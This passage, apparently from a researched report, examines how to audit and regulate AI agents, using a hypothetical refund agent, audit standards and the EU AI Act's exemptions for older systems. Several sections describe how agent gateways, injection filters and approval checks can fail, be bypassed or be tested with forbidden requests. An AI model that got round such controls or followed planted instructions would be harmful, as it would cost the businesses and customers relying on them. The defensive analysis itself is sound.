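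The audits that did appear looked suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below that threshold. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

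Employers had a reason to withhold bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish evidence of bias and still comply fully, but job applicants could then use that evidence in court. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Connecticut's new law on such tools, which takes effect in October 2027, may reduce this problem. It requires notices instead of audits, but it gives employers more reason to test honestly because, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

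Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find and showed that missing demographic data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8, even in published figures. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, but all were women and the tool advanced 10 of them, the true rate for women is 50 in 150 and the ratio is 0.67. The auditor could still report 0.8 without an arithmetical error.

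An agent's owner can narrow the audit's scope in much the same way. If the owner defines the audited system as "refunds issued through the gateway", the audit excludes the old script, and the gateway passes every check.

### Numbers that improve by themselves

The city agency that enforces Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the state comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The agency would therefore have received few complaints whether or not employers obeyed the law.

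The comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also repeated the agency's own review of 32 companies. The agency had found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence, though none has been proved. But all 32 companies had already published an audit, so they were probably among the more diligent.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Those were arguably the most important recommendations, because without them the agency still can't tell whether complaints are rare because the law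 is working or because the hotline is failing to pick up violations.

Many of the numbers agents produce can look good even when a control is failing. If the injection filter catches fewer attacks this month, there may have been fewer attacks, or attackers may have learned to get past it. A clerk who stops reading approval requests will clear them faster, so average waiting times will improve.

### Can a simple certificate reduce harm?

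The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic protections such as firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on user accounts. The NCSC reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than uncertified ones. In a speech published for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister said this proved the scheme improved security.

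The figure can't prove that, because organisations choose whether to apply. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Companies that volunteer for a security check were probably already more careful and might have made fewer claims anyway. The figure also comes from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Companies may be less likely to claim on a free policy they have forgotten than on one they chose and paid for.

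Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If certification had no effect, companies without a certificate would have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim as those that applied. An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, which CyberSmart (2024) repeats, would require a factor of five. The scheme probably does some good, but nobody can tell how much from these figures. A better comparison would count claims before and after certification at companies that obtained the certificate only because a customer insisted.

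The scheme's basic level relies on a questionnaire that companies answer about themselves. A dishonest company could pass without doing anything, so the check is weak by the test for theatre. But an honest company that is behind on its updates has to install them before it can pass. A requirement can therefore reduce risk among people who take it seriously, even if its check can't catch someone who lies. TRUSTe's rules could not protect visitors' inboxes in this way because they allowed the behaviour that visitors objected to.

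### Paperwork that leads to control

Defenders of visible requirements also argue that paperwork leads to real control. A rule that every agent must be registered gives somebody the budget to look for agents. The register then shows which agents have no gateway, and staff can use the logs kept for an auditor to set a sensible refund limit.

New York offers some support for this. A different law requires city agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, and the March 2026 report listed a record number, according to a city spokesperson quoted in City & State (2026). Agencies report their own tools, so the list probably has gaps, and a longer list may just mean that they are using more of them. Even so, the city can now ask about tools it might not otherwise have known about.

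Local Law 144 had useful effects too. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had complied by no longer using automated tools for jobs in New York. The weaknesses that Gerchick and colleagues found were visible only because the law made employers publish something. The poor audits will have been useful if those findings lead to a stricter law.

But the second step often doesn't happen. Power's account suggests that this is because the people who maintain a register have little reason to ask for more once it satisfies the auditor, and maintaining it takes time they could have spent revoking keys. A reasonable way to judge early paperwork is by the decisions it led to. If the owner's register of payment keys has existed for a year and nobody has revoked a key, it probably isn't a first step towards stronger controls.

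### Four common additions to the refund agent

The refund agent's owner could write a policy that the agent must never refund more than the price of the order. An auditor who checks only that the policy exists and has a recent date will pass it whatever the agent does. The policy becomes useful when each rule names the part of the system that enforces it and the latest test of that part. It also gives staff the authority to shut down the old script, which breaks the policy.

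A log nobody reads will still pass a check on whether the company keeps records for a year. An unread log is enough if the owner keeps it only to investigate losses later, but it is theatre if the owner presents it as a way of detecting fraud. To test that claim, the owner could issue an odd but harmless refund to a test account and see how long it takes for anyone to ask about it.

The usual evidence that the approval button works is a clerk's name beside every large refund. But a clerk worn down by constant requests produces the same record as a careful one. Planting wrongful refunds, as suggested earlier, would show whether clerks are checking what they approve.

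A gateway in observe-only mode checks every call against its rules and records violations, but blocks nothing. Its owner can truthfully report that it inspects all 10,000 calls a day. Starting in this mode is sensible because it exposes faulty rules before they block proper calls, which is why Microsoft gave Windows administrators an audit mode. Suppose the gateway flags 300 refunds in its first month, and a clerk finds that 280 of them were proper and were flagged only because the rule ignored postage. The owner can correct the rule before turning on blocking, so those 280 customers are not wrongly refused.

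If nobody examines the 300 refunds, wrongful ones will still go through the next month. The owner should therefore set an end date for the trial and, once blocking is on, submit a forbidden refund to see whether any money moves. Until then the gateway may do more harm than good, because it has stopped no refunds and, like LiteLLM, gives attackers another target.

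## What should an auditor test, and what can the opinion claim?

Suppose the refund agent's owner has switched the gateway from observing to blocking, and asks an outside auditor for an opinion to show the company's bank. The auditor can give a useful opinion on a narrow claim that covers a fixed period and named versions of the agent's parts. No amount of testing would support a broad claim such as "the agent is secure". Existing types of audit reports and certificates cover quite different things.

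### Reasonable and limited assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets rules for accountants who give opinions on matters other than past accounts. The auditor measures the subject against stated criteria and reports at one of two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, such as "the gateway operated effectively from April to September". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest the claim is wrong. An auditor who had read one configuration file and interviewed two employees could truthfully report finding nothing. The IAASB requires enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more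 than inconsequential", but the amount of work can still vary widely, so readers of a limited-assurance report should first check what the auditor did.

Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB treats the risk of a wrong conclusion as a matter of professional judgement. It also says that even reasonable assurance is not absolute, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

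Reasonable and limited assurance require equally good criteria, so an owner whose claim is too vague for reasonable assurance can't get limited assurance instead. The owner could ask for agreed-upon procedures, in which the auditor runs an agreed list of tests and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. For a control that is only a few weeks old, the most an auditor can honestly report may be "we submitted 40 forbidden refunds and the payment service paid none."

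### SOC 2 reports

Delve's clients wanted a SOC 2 report, an American report on a service company's controls. It comes in two types. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

In an example of Type II work from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and checks that the company cancelled their access. A Type I auditor would only examine the cancellation procedure. For the refund agent, a Type I auditor could confirm that the gateway's rule would block an excessive refund, even if the owner had installed the gateway the day before the check and switched it off the day after.

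An owner who adds a control late therefore has to wait for the stronger report. If the gateway started blocking on 1 April 2026, the owner can't have a six-month Type II report on it before October. That report also won't cover the year or more in which the agent issued refunds without a gateway.

The audited company makes most of the decisions about scope. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), its management identifies the system, picks the categories of criteria (such as security or privacy), and sets the type and period of the report. Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) adds that management may exclude, or "carve out", its suppliers' work. The refund agent's owner could carve out the model's supplier. A clean Type II report might then cover neither the model nor the old script.

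A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and their results, which makes it much more informative than a badge on a website. Its use is restricted to readers who know the system well enough to interpret the report.

The criteria are also changing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports. In November it proposed new rules for how a company must describe the audited system, according to the magazine's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The description rules may matter more for agents, because the description determines what the auditor examines.

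### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited body can certify that a company has a working management system, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate covers this system, not how an agent behaves. The refund agent's owner could earn one without anyone submitting a forbidden refund as a test.

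AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, does require such tests. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), explains who does what in its *Response to Consultation*, written in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, and AIUC repeatedly tests the agent, then decides whether to issue the certificate. In one example, involving an unauthorised refund, the auditor would look for rules on which tools the agent may use, limits on transactions, and records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent do things it shouldn't.

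Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says its auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. These checks give much more direct evidence about the agent than a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate normally does.

The standard has respectable contributors, including the Cloud Security Alliance, which lists Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco as others. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC is a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic.

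Zeltser's main worry is that AIUC has too many jobs. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's team also helps the client fix gaps in its policies and technical controls before the tests, so AIUC later tests arrangements that it helped to make. The accountants' ethics code calls this a self-review threat and treats it as a danger to independence. Schellman stays out of the advisory work and acts only as assessor.

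AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would cost the company money. This is fair to the extent that AIUC, and not another insurer, pays the claims. AIUC is open about its commercial interest, and it told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate does not guarantee safety and that relying on a few assurance providers could itself create false confidence.

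In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 frameworks. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Calling the review independent seems an overstatement if AIUC keeps all its present roles.

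Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the vendor chooses them. They should also ask for the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What developers publish

An auditor who can't test a supplier's agent directly will find little public evidence from the supplier to rely on. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

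Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about external testing. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on a system's risks and tests. The others might have one for the underlying model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

Certificates were much easier to find than test results. Only five agents had no documented compliance standard. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, came with SOC 2 and other compliance documents. A security firm had also tried to break into the system, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

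Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four replied with substantive comments. An auditor with a contract can demand evidence that isn't public, and some developers have published more since, including the tests of Claude Code's and Codex's action checks. The index also leaves out agents built for a single purpose or for use inside one company, so it would not have included the refund agent.

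Even excellent evidence from a supplier would leave the owner's part of the system untested. For example, the supplier of the refund agent's model has no way of knowing about the old script. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits, and to check the customer's own configuration.

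### Systems that nobody built for the standard

An agent from early 2025 will fail some requirements written later. Other industries have also had to decide what to do with old systems, and two of their methods apply quite well to AI agents.

PCI DSS, the payment card security standard that Target held a certificate for, allows compensating controls. These are substitute safeguards for a company that can't meet a requirement for a documented technical or business reason. The substitute must satisfy four conditions:

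- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
- It provides comparable protection.
- It goes beyond what the standard already requires.
- It is proportionate to the added risk of not meeting the requirement.

A rule might require every agent to use payment keys that expire within an hour, when the payment service issues only permanent ones. As a substitute, the owner could keep the key inside the gateway and have the payment service accept it only from the gateway's network address. The rule is meant to make a stolen key useless, and the substitute largely does that, although a thief who took over the gateway could still use the key. If another rule already required the gateway's log, the log would not count towards the substitute. The substitute also needs to be stronger for a key that can issue refunds of any size than for a key limited to $50 refunds.

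Calling the protection "comparable" is a judgement, and the company that wants the exception has an incentive to judge generously. But in this case the auditor can test the claim by copying the key to another machine and trying to refund a dollar.

The current version of PCI DSS also says that a compensating control can't make up for a task the company has already missed, and it requires assessors to review each control every year. By the same logic, a log that the refund agent's owner added in April could not make up for the missing records from January.

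IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has had a clause on legacy software since 2015. The clause covers products lawfully on the market whose manufacturers can't show that they developed them to the current standard. The manufacturer first reviews reports of incidents and near-incidents and assesses the risk of continued use. It compares the documents it has with those the standard requires, and decides which missing ones would reduce risk if produced now. It doesn't have to recreate everything, but it must at least have records of system tests. Finally, it records which version it is keeping in use and why.

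The middle step is the most useful for agents. For the refund agent, compiling the missing list of payment keys would reveal the script, while writing a design document dated 2025 would make nobody safer. The last step needs more care with an agent than with an infusion pump, because the supplier can replace the model version that the reasons refer to. A record of few incidents is also less reassuring when most wrongful refunds look like proper ones.

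### Fixing the claim

The refund agent's owner starts with the claim "our AI refund process is secure". The legal blog Data Protection Report suggests asking what a system may do, what it may not do, and how it enforces those limits. Here, answering those questions produces a claim an auditor can test: "From 1 April to 30 September 2026, the gateway stopped the refund agent from refunding more than the price of an order."

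AIUC would also have the auditor record the exact system that such a claim covers, including the model and prompt versions, the tools, the permissions, the spending limits and the steps that need a person's approval. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the system has changed.

This claim covers only the agent, not the script. The IAASB allows an opinion on one part of a larger subject, but asks the auditor to consider whether that part meets readers' needs. Its example is a company that reports on its successful environmental programmes and leaves out larger ones that did worse. The bank presumably cares about all refunds, so the auditor should either widen the claim or describe the script prominently in the report.

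### Finding what the owner left out

The auditor compares the owner's register of agents with records that other people keep. Bills from model suppliers can reveal an agent that runs entirely on a supplier's servers, but not one that somebody uses for free. Network traffic from the company's machines to model suppliers can reveal the free one. Neither record would reveal the old script, because it doesn't use a language model. To find it, the auditor needs the payment service's list of live keys, which shows two keys where the owner expected one.

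The number of refunds in the gateway's log should also match the number in the payment service's records. Suppose the log shows 366,000 refunds for the six months, about 2,000 a day, and the payment service's records show 370,100. The script accounts for the other 4,100. An auditor who sampled the gateway's log would never find these, however large the sample, because that log contains only refunds that went through the gateway. The sample has to come from the payment service's records. If the owner can't obtain those records, the auditor can't rule out other missing refunds and may have to decline to give an opinion.

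Next the auditor looks for routes that nobody has used yet. The auditor checks whether a program on the machine that runs the harness can connect directly to the payment service, and whether any sub-agent holds its own key. The auditor lists everyone who can change the gateway's rules, including any coding agent that can write to the place where the company stores them. The auditor then tests each possible route by trying to send a one-dollar refund to an account the company owns, which costs almost nothing if it works.

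### Submitting refunds that should fail

The auditor creates a test order for $10 and requests a refund of $10.01, which the gateway should refuse. The auditor also needs to request $10.00, which should succeed, because a gateway that refused everything would pass the first test. Other tests could include a second refund on the same order, two refunds at the same moment, and a refund with no order number.

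Some of these requests should arrive as customer emails, so that they test the whole system. But the model may decline a suspicious request before it reaches the gateway, which leaves the gateway untested. The auditor should therefore also send forbidden calls straight to the gateway with the agent's credentials. To support a claim about six months, the auditor must spread the tests over all six, say 50 in each month, without warning the staff who run the gateway.

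For each test, the auditor checks the payment service's own records to confirm that a payment the gateway logged as refused was not made. A gateway that a technician has put back into observe-only mode might record a violation and still let the payment through. The agent's account of events is even weaker evidence than the gateway's log. AIUC recommends relying on records of what the system did, such as tool calls and their results, and treating a model's summary of its own reasoning as an unverified explanation.

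Then the auditor stops the gateway, preferably on a copy of the system or during a quiet hour, and has the agent request a refund. No money should move. The auditor should repeat the test with partial failures, which are more common and which owners think about less. For example, the order database might be unreachable, or the gateway might restart without its rules, which in Microsoft's toolkit would allow every action. The auditor should also watch what happens when the gateway comes back, in case the agent has queued the same refund several times.

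An accountant will probably need outside specialists for much of this. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using external experts' work, effective for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. KPMG lists the audit team's skills among the issues AI raises for SOC 2 examinations.

### Changes during the period

The auditor also needs a list of everything that changed between April and September. Version histories and suppliers' notices are a good start, but the model's identifier in the logs is better, since a supplier can replace a model without the owner doing anything. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including changes to models, prompts, tools, permissions, approval thresholds and the kinds of customer the agent serves. If the owner can show that the rest of the system stayed the same, AIUC prefers to repeat only the affected tests.

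Suppose the supplier replaced the refund agent's model on 12 August, and on 3 September a developer gave the agent a tool for issuing store credit. The new model doesn't alter the gateway's rule, so the earlier tests of that rule still count. The new tool is a bigger problem for the audit, because store credit is worth money to a customer and the rule covers only refunds.

Auditors of American companies' financial controls already use this difference. Under the auditing standard AS 2201, they may rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if they confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company manages changes to its software properly. This approach suits a fixed rule in a gateway but not a language model, because the same version of a model can respond differently to two emails that mean the same thing.

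### What 300 clean trials show

An auditor can check an exact rule about past refunds without sampling, because a short program can compare all 366,000 of the agent's refunds with the order prices. The auditor needs to sample when a person has to read each case, for example to decide whether the agent opened the right customer's record or whether a customer had returned the goods.

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the agent's tool calls at random from the whole period, reads the case behind each one, and finds nothing wrong. By the earlier calculation for a record without failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the agent's calls were wrong. If the true rate had been 1%, a sample of 300 would have contained no wrong calls only about one time in 20. But the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, so a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong calls a day.

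| Random calls examined | Wrong calls found | Highest rate compatible with the result | Wrong calls a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

People would have to read 30,000 cases to bring the limit down to one wrong call a day. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, which is a good reason to cap total refunds rather than rely on sampling alone.

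The result also depends on what the auditor sampled. If the gateway should refuse only 10 of the day's 10,000 calls, a random sample of 300 will usually contain none of them, and a clean result is almost no evidence about refusals. The 300 forbidden requests that the auditor submitted are much better evidence. If the gateway lets through fewer than 1% of such requests, and 10 arrive each day, fewer than one gets through every ten days on average. This assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and differ enough from each other to count as 300 trials, since repeating the same $10.01 request 300 times would mostly show that the gateway handles that one request consistently.

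### Why the figure fails for attackers and new models

A random sample describes what happens when nobody is choosing the cases. An attacker chooses them. Suppose an injection filter misses 1% of malicious emails, and a fraudster sends 300 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

Suppose an auditor runs enough trials to conclude that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, a fraudster who made the same number of attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, since they learn from each refusal and can reuse an email that worked.

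For attacks, the auditor can more honestly report how much effort testers spent without breaking the control. For example, the opinion could say that two experienced testers, with access to the source code and ten working days, found no way to make the payment service refund more than the price of an order. A bank can compare that with the effort a thief might make for the amount at stake. This gives no error rate, and a third tester might succeed within hours.

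Replacing the model reduces the evidence an auditor can use. About 80 of the 300 randomly chosen calls came after the supplier replaced the model on 12 August. If the auditor assumes nothing about how similar the two models are, only those 80 count as evidence about the new one, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.7%, or 370 wrong calls a day. If the supplier replaces the model again in October, the report will contain no direct evidence about the agent the bank is dealing with.

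### Two draft opinions

Suppose that all the tests on the gateway came out well. The auditor could then sign something like this:

> In our opinion, from 1 April to 30 September 2026 the gateway operated effectively, in all material respects, to stop the refund agent from refunding more than the recorded price of an order. A separate script issued 4,100 refunds during this period without passing through the gateway. We give no opinion on those refunds, on store credit, on whether the recorded prices were correct, or on whether customers were entitled to their refunds. We compared all 366,000 of the agent's refunds with the recorded prices and found none above them. We submitted 300 requests that the gateway should have refused, 50 in each month, and the payment service paid none. When we stopped the gateway, the agent could not issue refunds. The supplier replaced the agent's model on 12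 August. This opinion does not extend to changes after 30 September.

The opinion's second paragraph covers the script because the first paragraph alone would give readers the wrong idea about the company's refunds. The opinion doesn't mention prompt injection because the gateway's rule limits the refund whether or not an email has misled the model, so the auditor doesn't need to know how often that happens.

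The owner's marketing department would probably prefer this version:

> The company's AI refund process is secure. Its gateway prevents unauthorised refunds and protects customers against prompt injection, and independent testing found it more than 99% reliable.

The same evidence does not support any of it. "Secure" is too vague for two auditors to apply in the same way. The gateway can't prevent unauthorised refunds by a script that doesn't use it, and it would allow a refund for a customer who lied about a missing parcel. The 99% comes from a sample of ordinary tool calls, most of which involved no attack and nothing the gateway needed to refuse.

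If the bank wants to know whether the payment service could have refunded too much by any route, the auditor has to report that the controls were inadequate, even if all 4,100 of the script's refunds were correct, because nothing checked them. To get a better answer, the owner would have to revoke the script's key or send its refunds through the gateway, then operate the new arrangement long enough to audit it.

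## How should regulators treat agents deployed before the rules?

A bank can decline to rely on an auditor's report it finds inadequate, but a regulator has to decide whether the agent may keep running in the meantime, and usually has to write one rule for many agents that nobody has audited. The European Union's rule, the most detailed so far, exempts many older systems until someone significantly changes their design. Adding a bolt-on control could therefore end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change.

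### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. It also says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Issuing refunds isn't on the high-risk list, so the refund agent would escape these duties even if it were new.

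But suppose the same company also built a hiring agent that has read CVs, ranked applicants and sent rejections since 2025. That agent is high-risk, and the Act's requirements for such systems include risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

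These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

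Under Article 111(2) of the amended Act, the rules apply to operators of systems already on the market or in service when the duties start only if those systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date. The company could therefore use its hiring agent indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, so a city government with an identical hiring agent would have two years and eight months after the duties start to comply.

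The postponement also enlarged the exemption, because the cut-off for old systems moved with the start date. Under the original Act, a hiring agent launched in spring 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but it can now qualify for the exemption.

Exempt systems must still obey other laws, including data protection law, and the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring apply to systems of any age. The amended Act's labelling rule also covers old systems. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images or sound to mark the output as artificial, and it gave those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Marking output is presumably much easier than documenting an old system's training data, but the rule shows that legislators were willing to set private companies a deadline for old systems.

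### New copies of an old system

Recital 39, in the amending regulation's explanatory introduction, extends the exemption to later copies. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off, it may keep supplying units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a vendor that sold one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 could sell a thousand more unchanged copies in 2030.

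This makes good sense for a machine built in identical units. It is harder to apply to agents, because two customers with the same software may give it different prompts, tools and permissions. If those count as part of the design, almost every customer has a separate system with its own date. If they don't, a vendor could treat an agent that suggests interview times and an agent that rejects applicants as copies of one product. The recital doesn't settle this. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital can't override the articles.

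### Is a new control a significant change?

The Act doesn't define a significant change in design, but a recital in the original version treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act does define. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

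An exempt hiring agent never had an initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) identifies a similar gap for general-purpose systems with agentic features, which often start without an assessed purpose. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

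Read literally, the definition includes changes that improve compliance. A rule that a recruiter must approve every rejection "affects" compliance with the human oversight requirement by improving it. CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral because even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class can qualify. CERRE also lists new filter settings, replacement guardrails and changes to human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance.

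Older EU product law suggests the opposite. As CERRE explains, the test in the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, is whether a change has created a new hazard or raised the level of risk. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, applies a similar test to software updates. The test is whether an update opens new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A rule that only blocks actions would rarely meet either test. A gateway that holds all the agent's keys might, because it gives attackers a new target, as Capital One's firewall did.

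No authority has applied these tests to an exempt agent. For the hiring agent, the most sensible reading seems to be that a control counts if it could create a new risk for applicants.

| Addition to the hiring agent | Effect on applicants | Is it a significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| A log that the agent can't edit | None | Probably not |
| A recruiter approves every rejection | The ranking is the same, but a person can correct it | It shouldn't be, but a literal reading could include it |
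| A filter drops CVs that seem to contain planted instructions | Some honest applicants may lose their chance | Quite possibly |
| A second model adjusts the ranking to reduce bias | Different people get interviews | Probably |
| A tool analyses applicants' videos | The agent judges people on new evidence | Almost certainly |

The filter is the hardest case because it is an ordinary security measure. An applicant who writes "please ignore the gap in my employment history" might trigger it, and if this happened more often to people writing in a second language, the filter would add a kind of discrimination that the original agent didn't have.

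If every added control counts as a significant change, the law discourages retrofits. A company that made recruiters approve rejections would have to put the whole agent through a conformity assessment, including the parts a supplier built, while a company that let its agent go on rejecting people unsupervised would keep the exemption. If no added control counts, a company could replace the controls around its agent every year while the old design stayed exempt. Those controls might be good, but nobody would have to check whether the agent ranked applicants fairly.

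CERRE warns against interpreting "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. To prevent abuse, it suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. That would catch a company that rebuilt its hiring agent in twelve monthly steps. But the proposal is for systems that have gone through an assessment, and to apply it to exempt systems, somebody would first have to find them. The Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. Exempt systems are presumably not in it, so regulators may not know that they exist.

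Replacing an agent's model may end more exemptions than adding a gateway. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. This may be a substantial modification, depending on what the initial assessment anticipated, but an exempt agent has no such assessment. Companies that rent a model can rarely keep the same version for many years, so their exemptions may be temporary.

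A company that substantially modifies an agent it bought also becomes that agent's provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The amended Act makes these duties somewhat easier to meet by requiring the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can be fined if it doesn't. Anyone designing a gateway for another company's agent would want this information. However, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

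### What the Commission has published so far

The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information. These guidelines would be the natural place to say whether adding a control that only restricts an agent ends the agent's exemption.

The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are further along. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, reports that a provider that markets a system for almost any use, without consistently excluding the high-risk ones, would be treated as intending those uses too. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the system ranking applicants. More general-purpose agents could therefore be high-risk than their vendors expect. Slaughter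 and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026 and that there is no formal timetable for adoption, only a plan to finish before the duties start.

Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, discussed agents in November as one of two possible topics for future advice. For now, the hiring agent's owner has to decide without an official answer. The safest course is to add any controls before 2 December 2027, because only changes made on or after that date can end the exemption.

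### Loophole or legal certainty?

Critics attacked the exemption while the amendments were still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system launched before the cut-off might stay outside the law indefinitely. Lagodinsky and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, feared that companies would rush risky systems onto the market before the duties start.

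Caroli's reading matches the final text. The fear of a rush is also plausible, since launching early saves the cost of compliance. But none of the critics offered figures, and a rush would be hard to distinguish from the rapid growth in agents already under way. A company that launched early would also have to leave its design mostly unchanged afterwards, which is a real disadvantage when competitors are improving their agents every few months.

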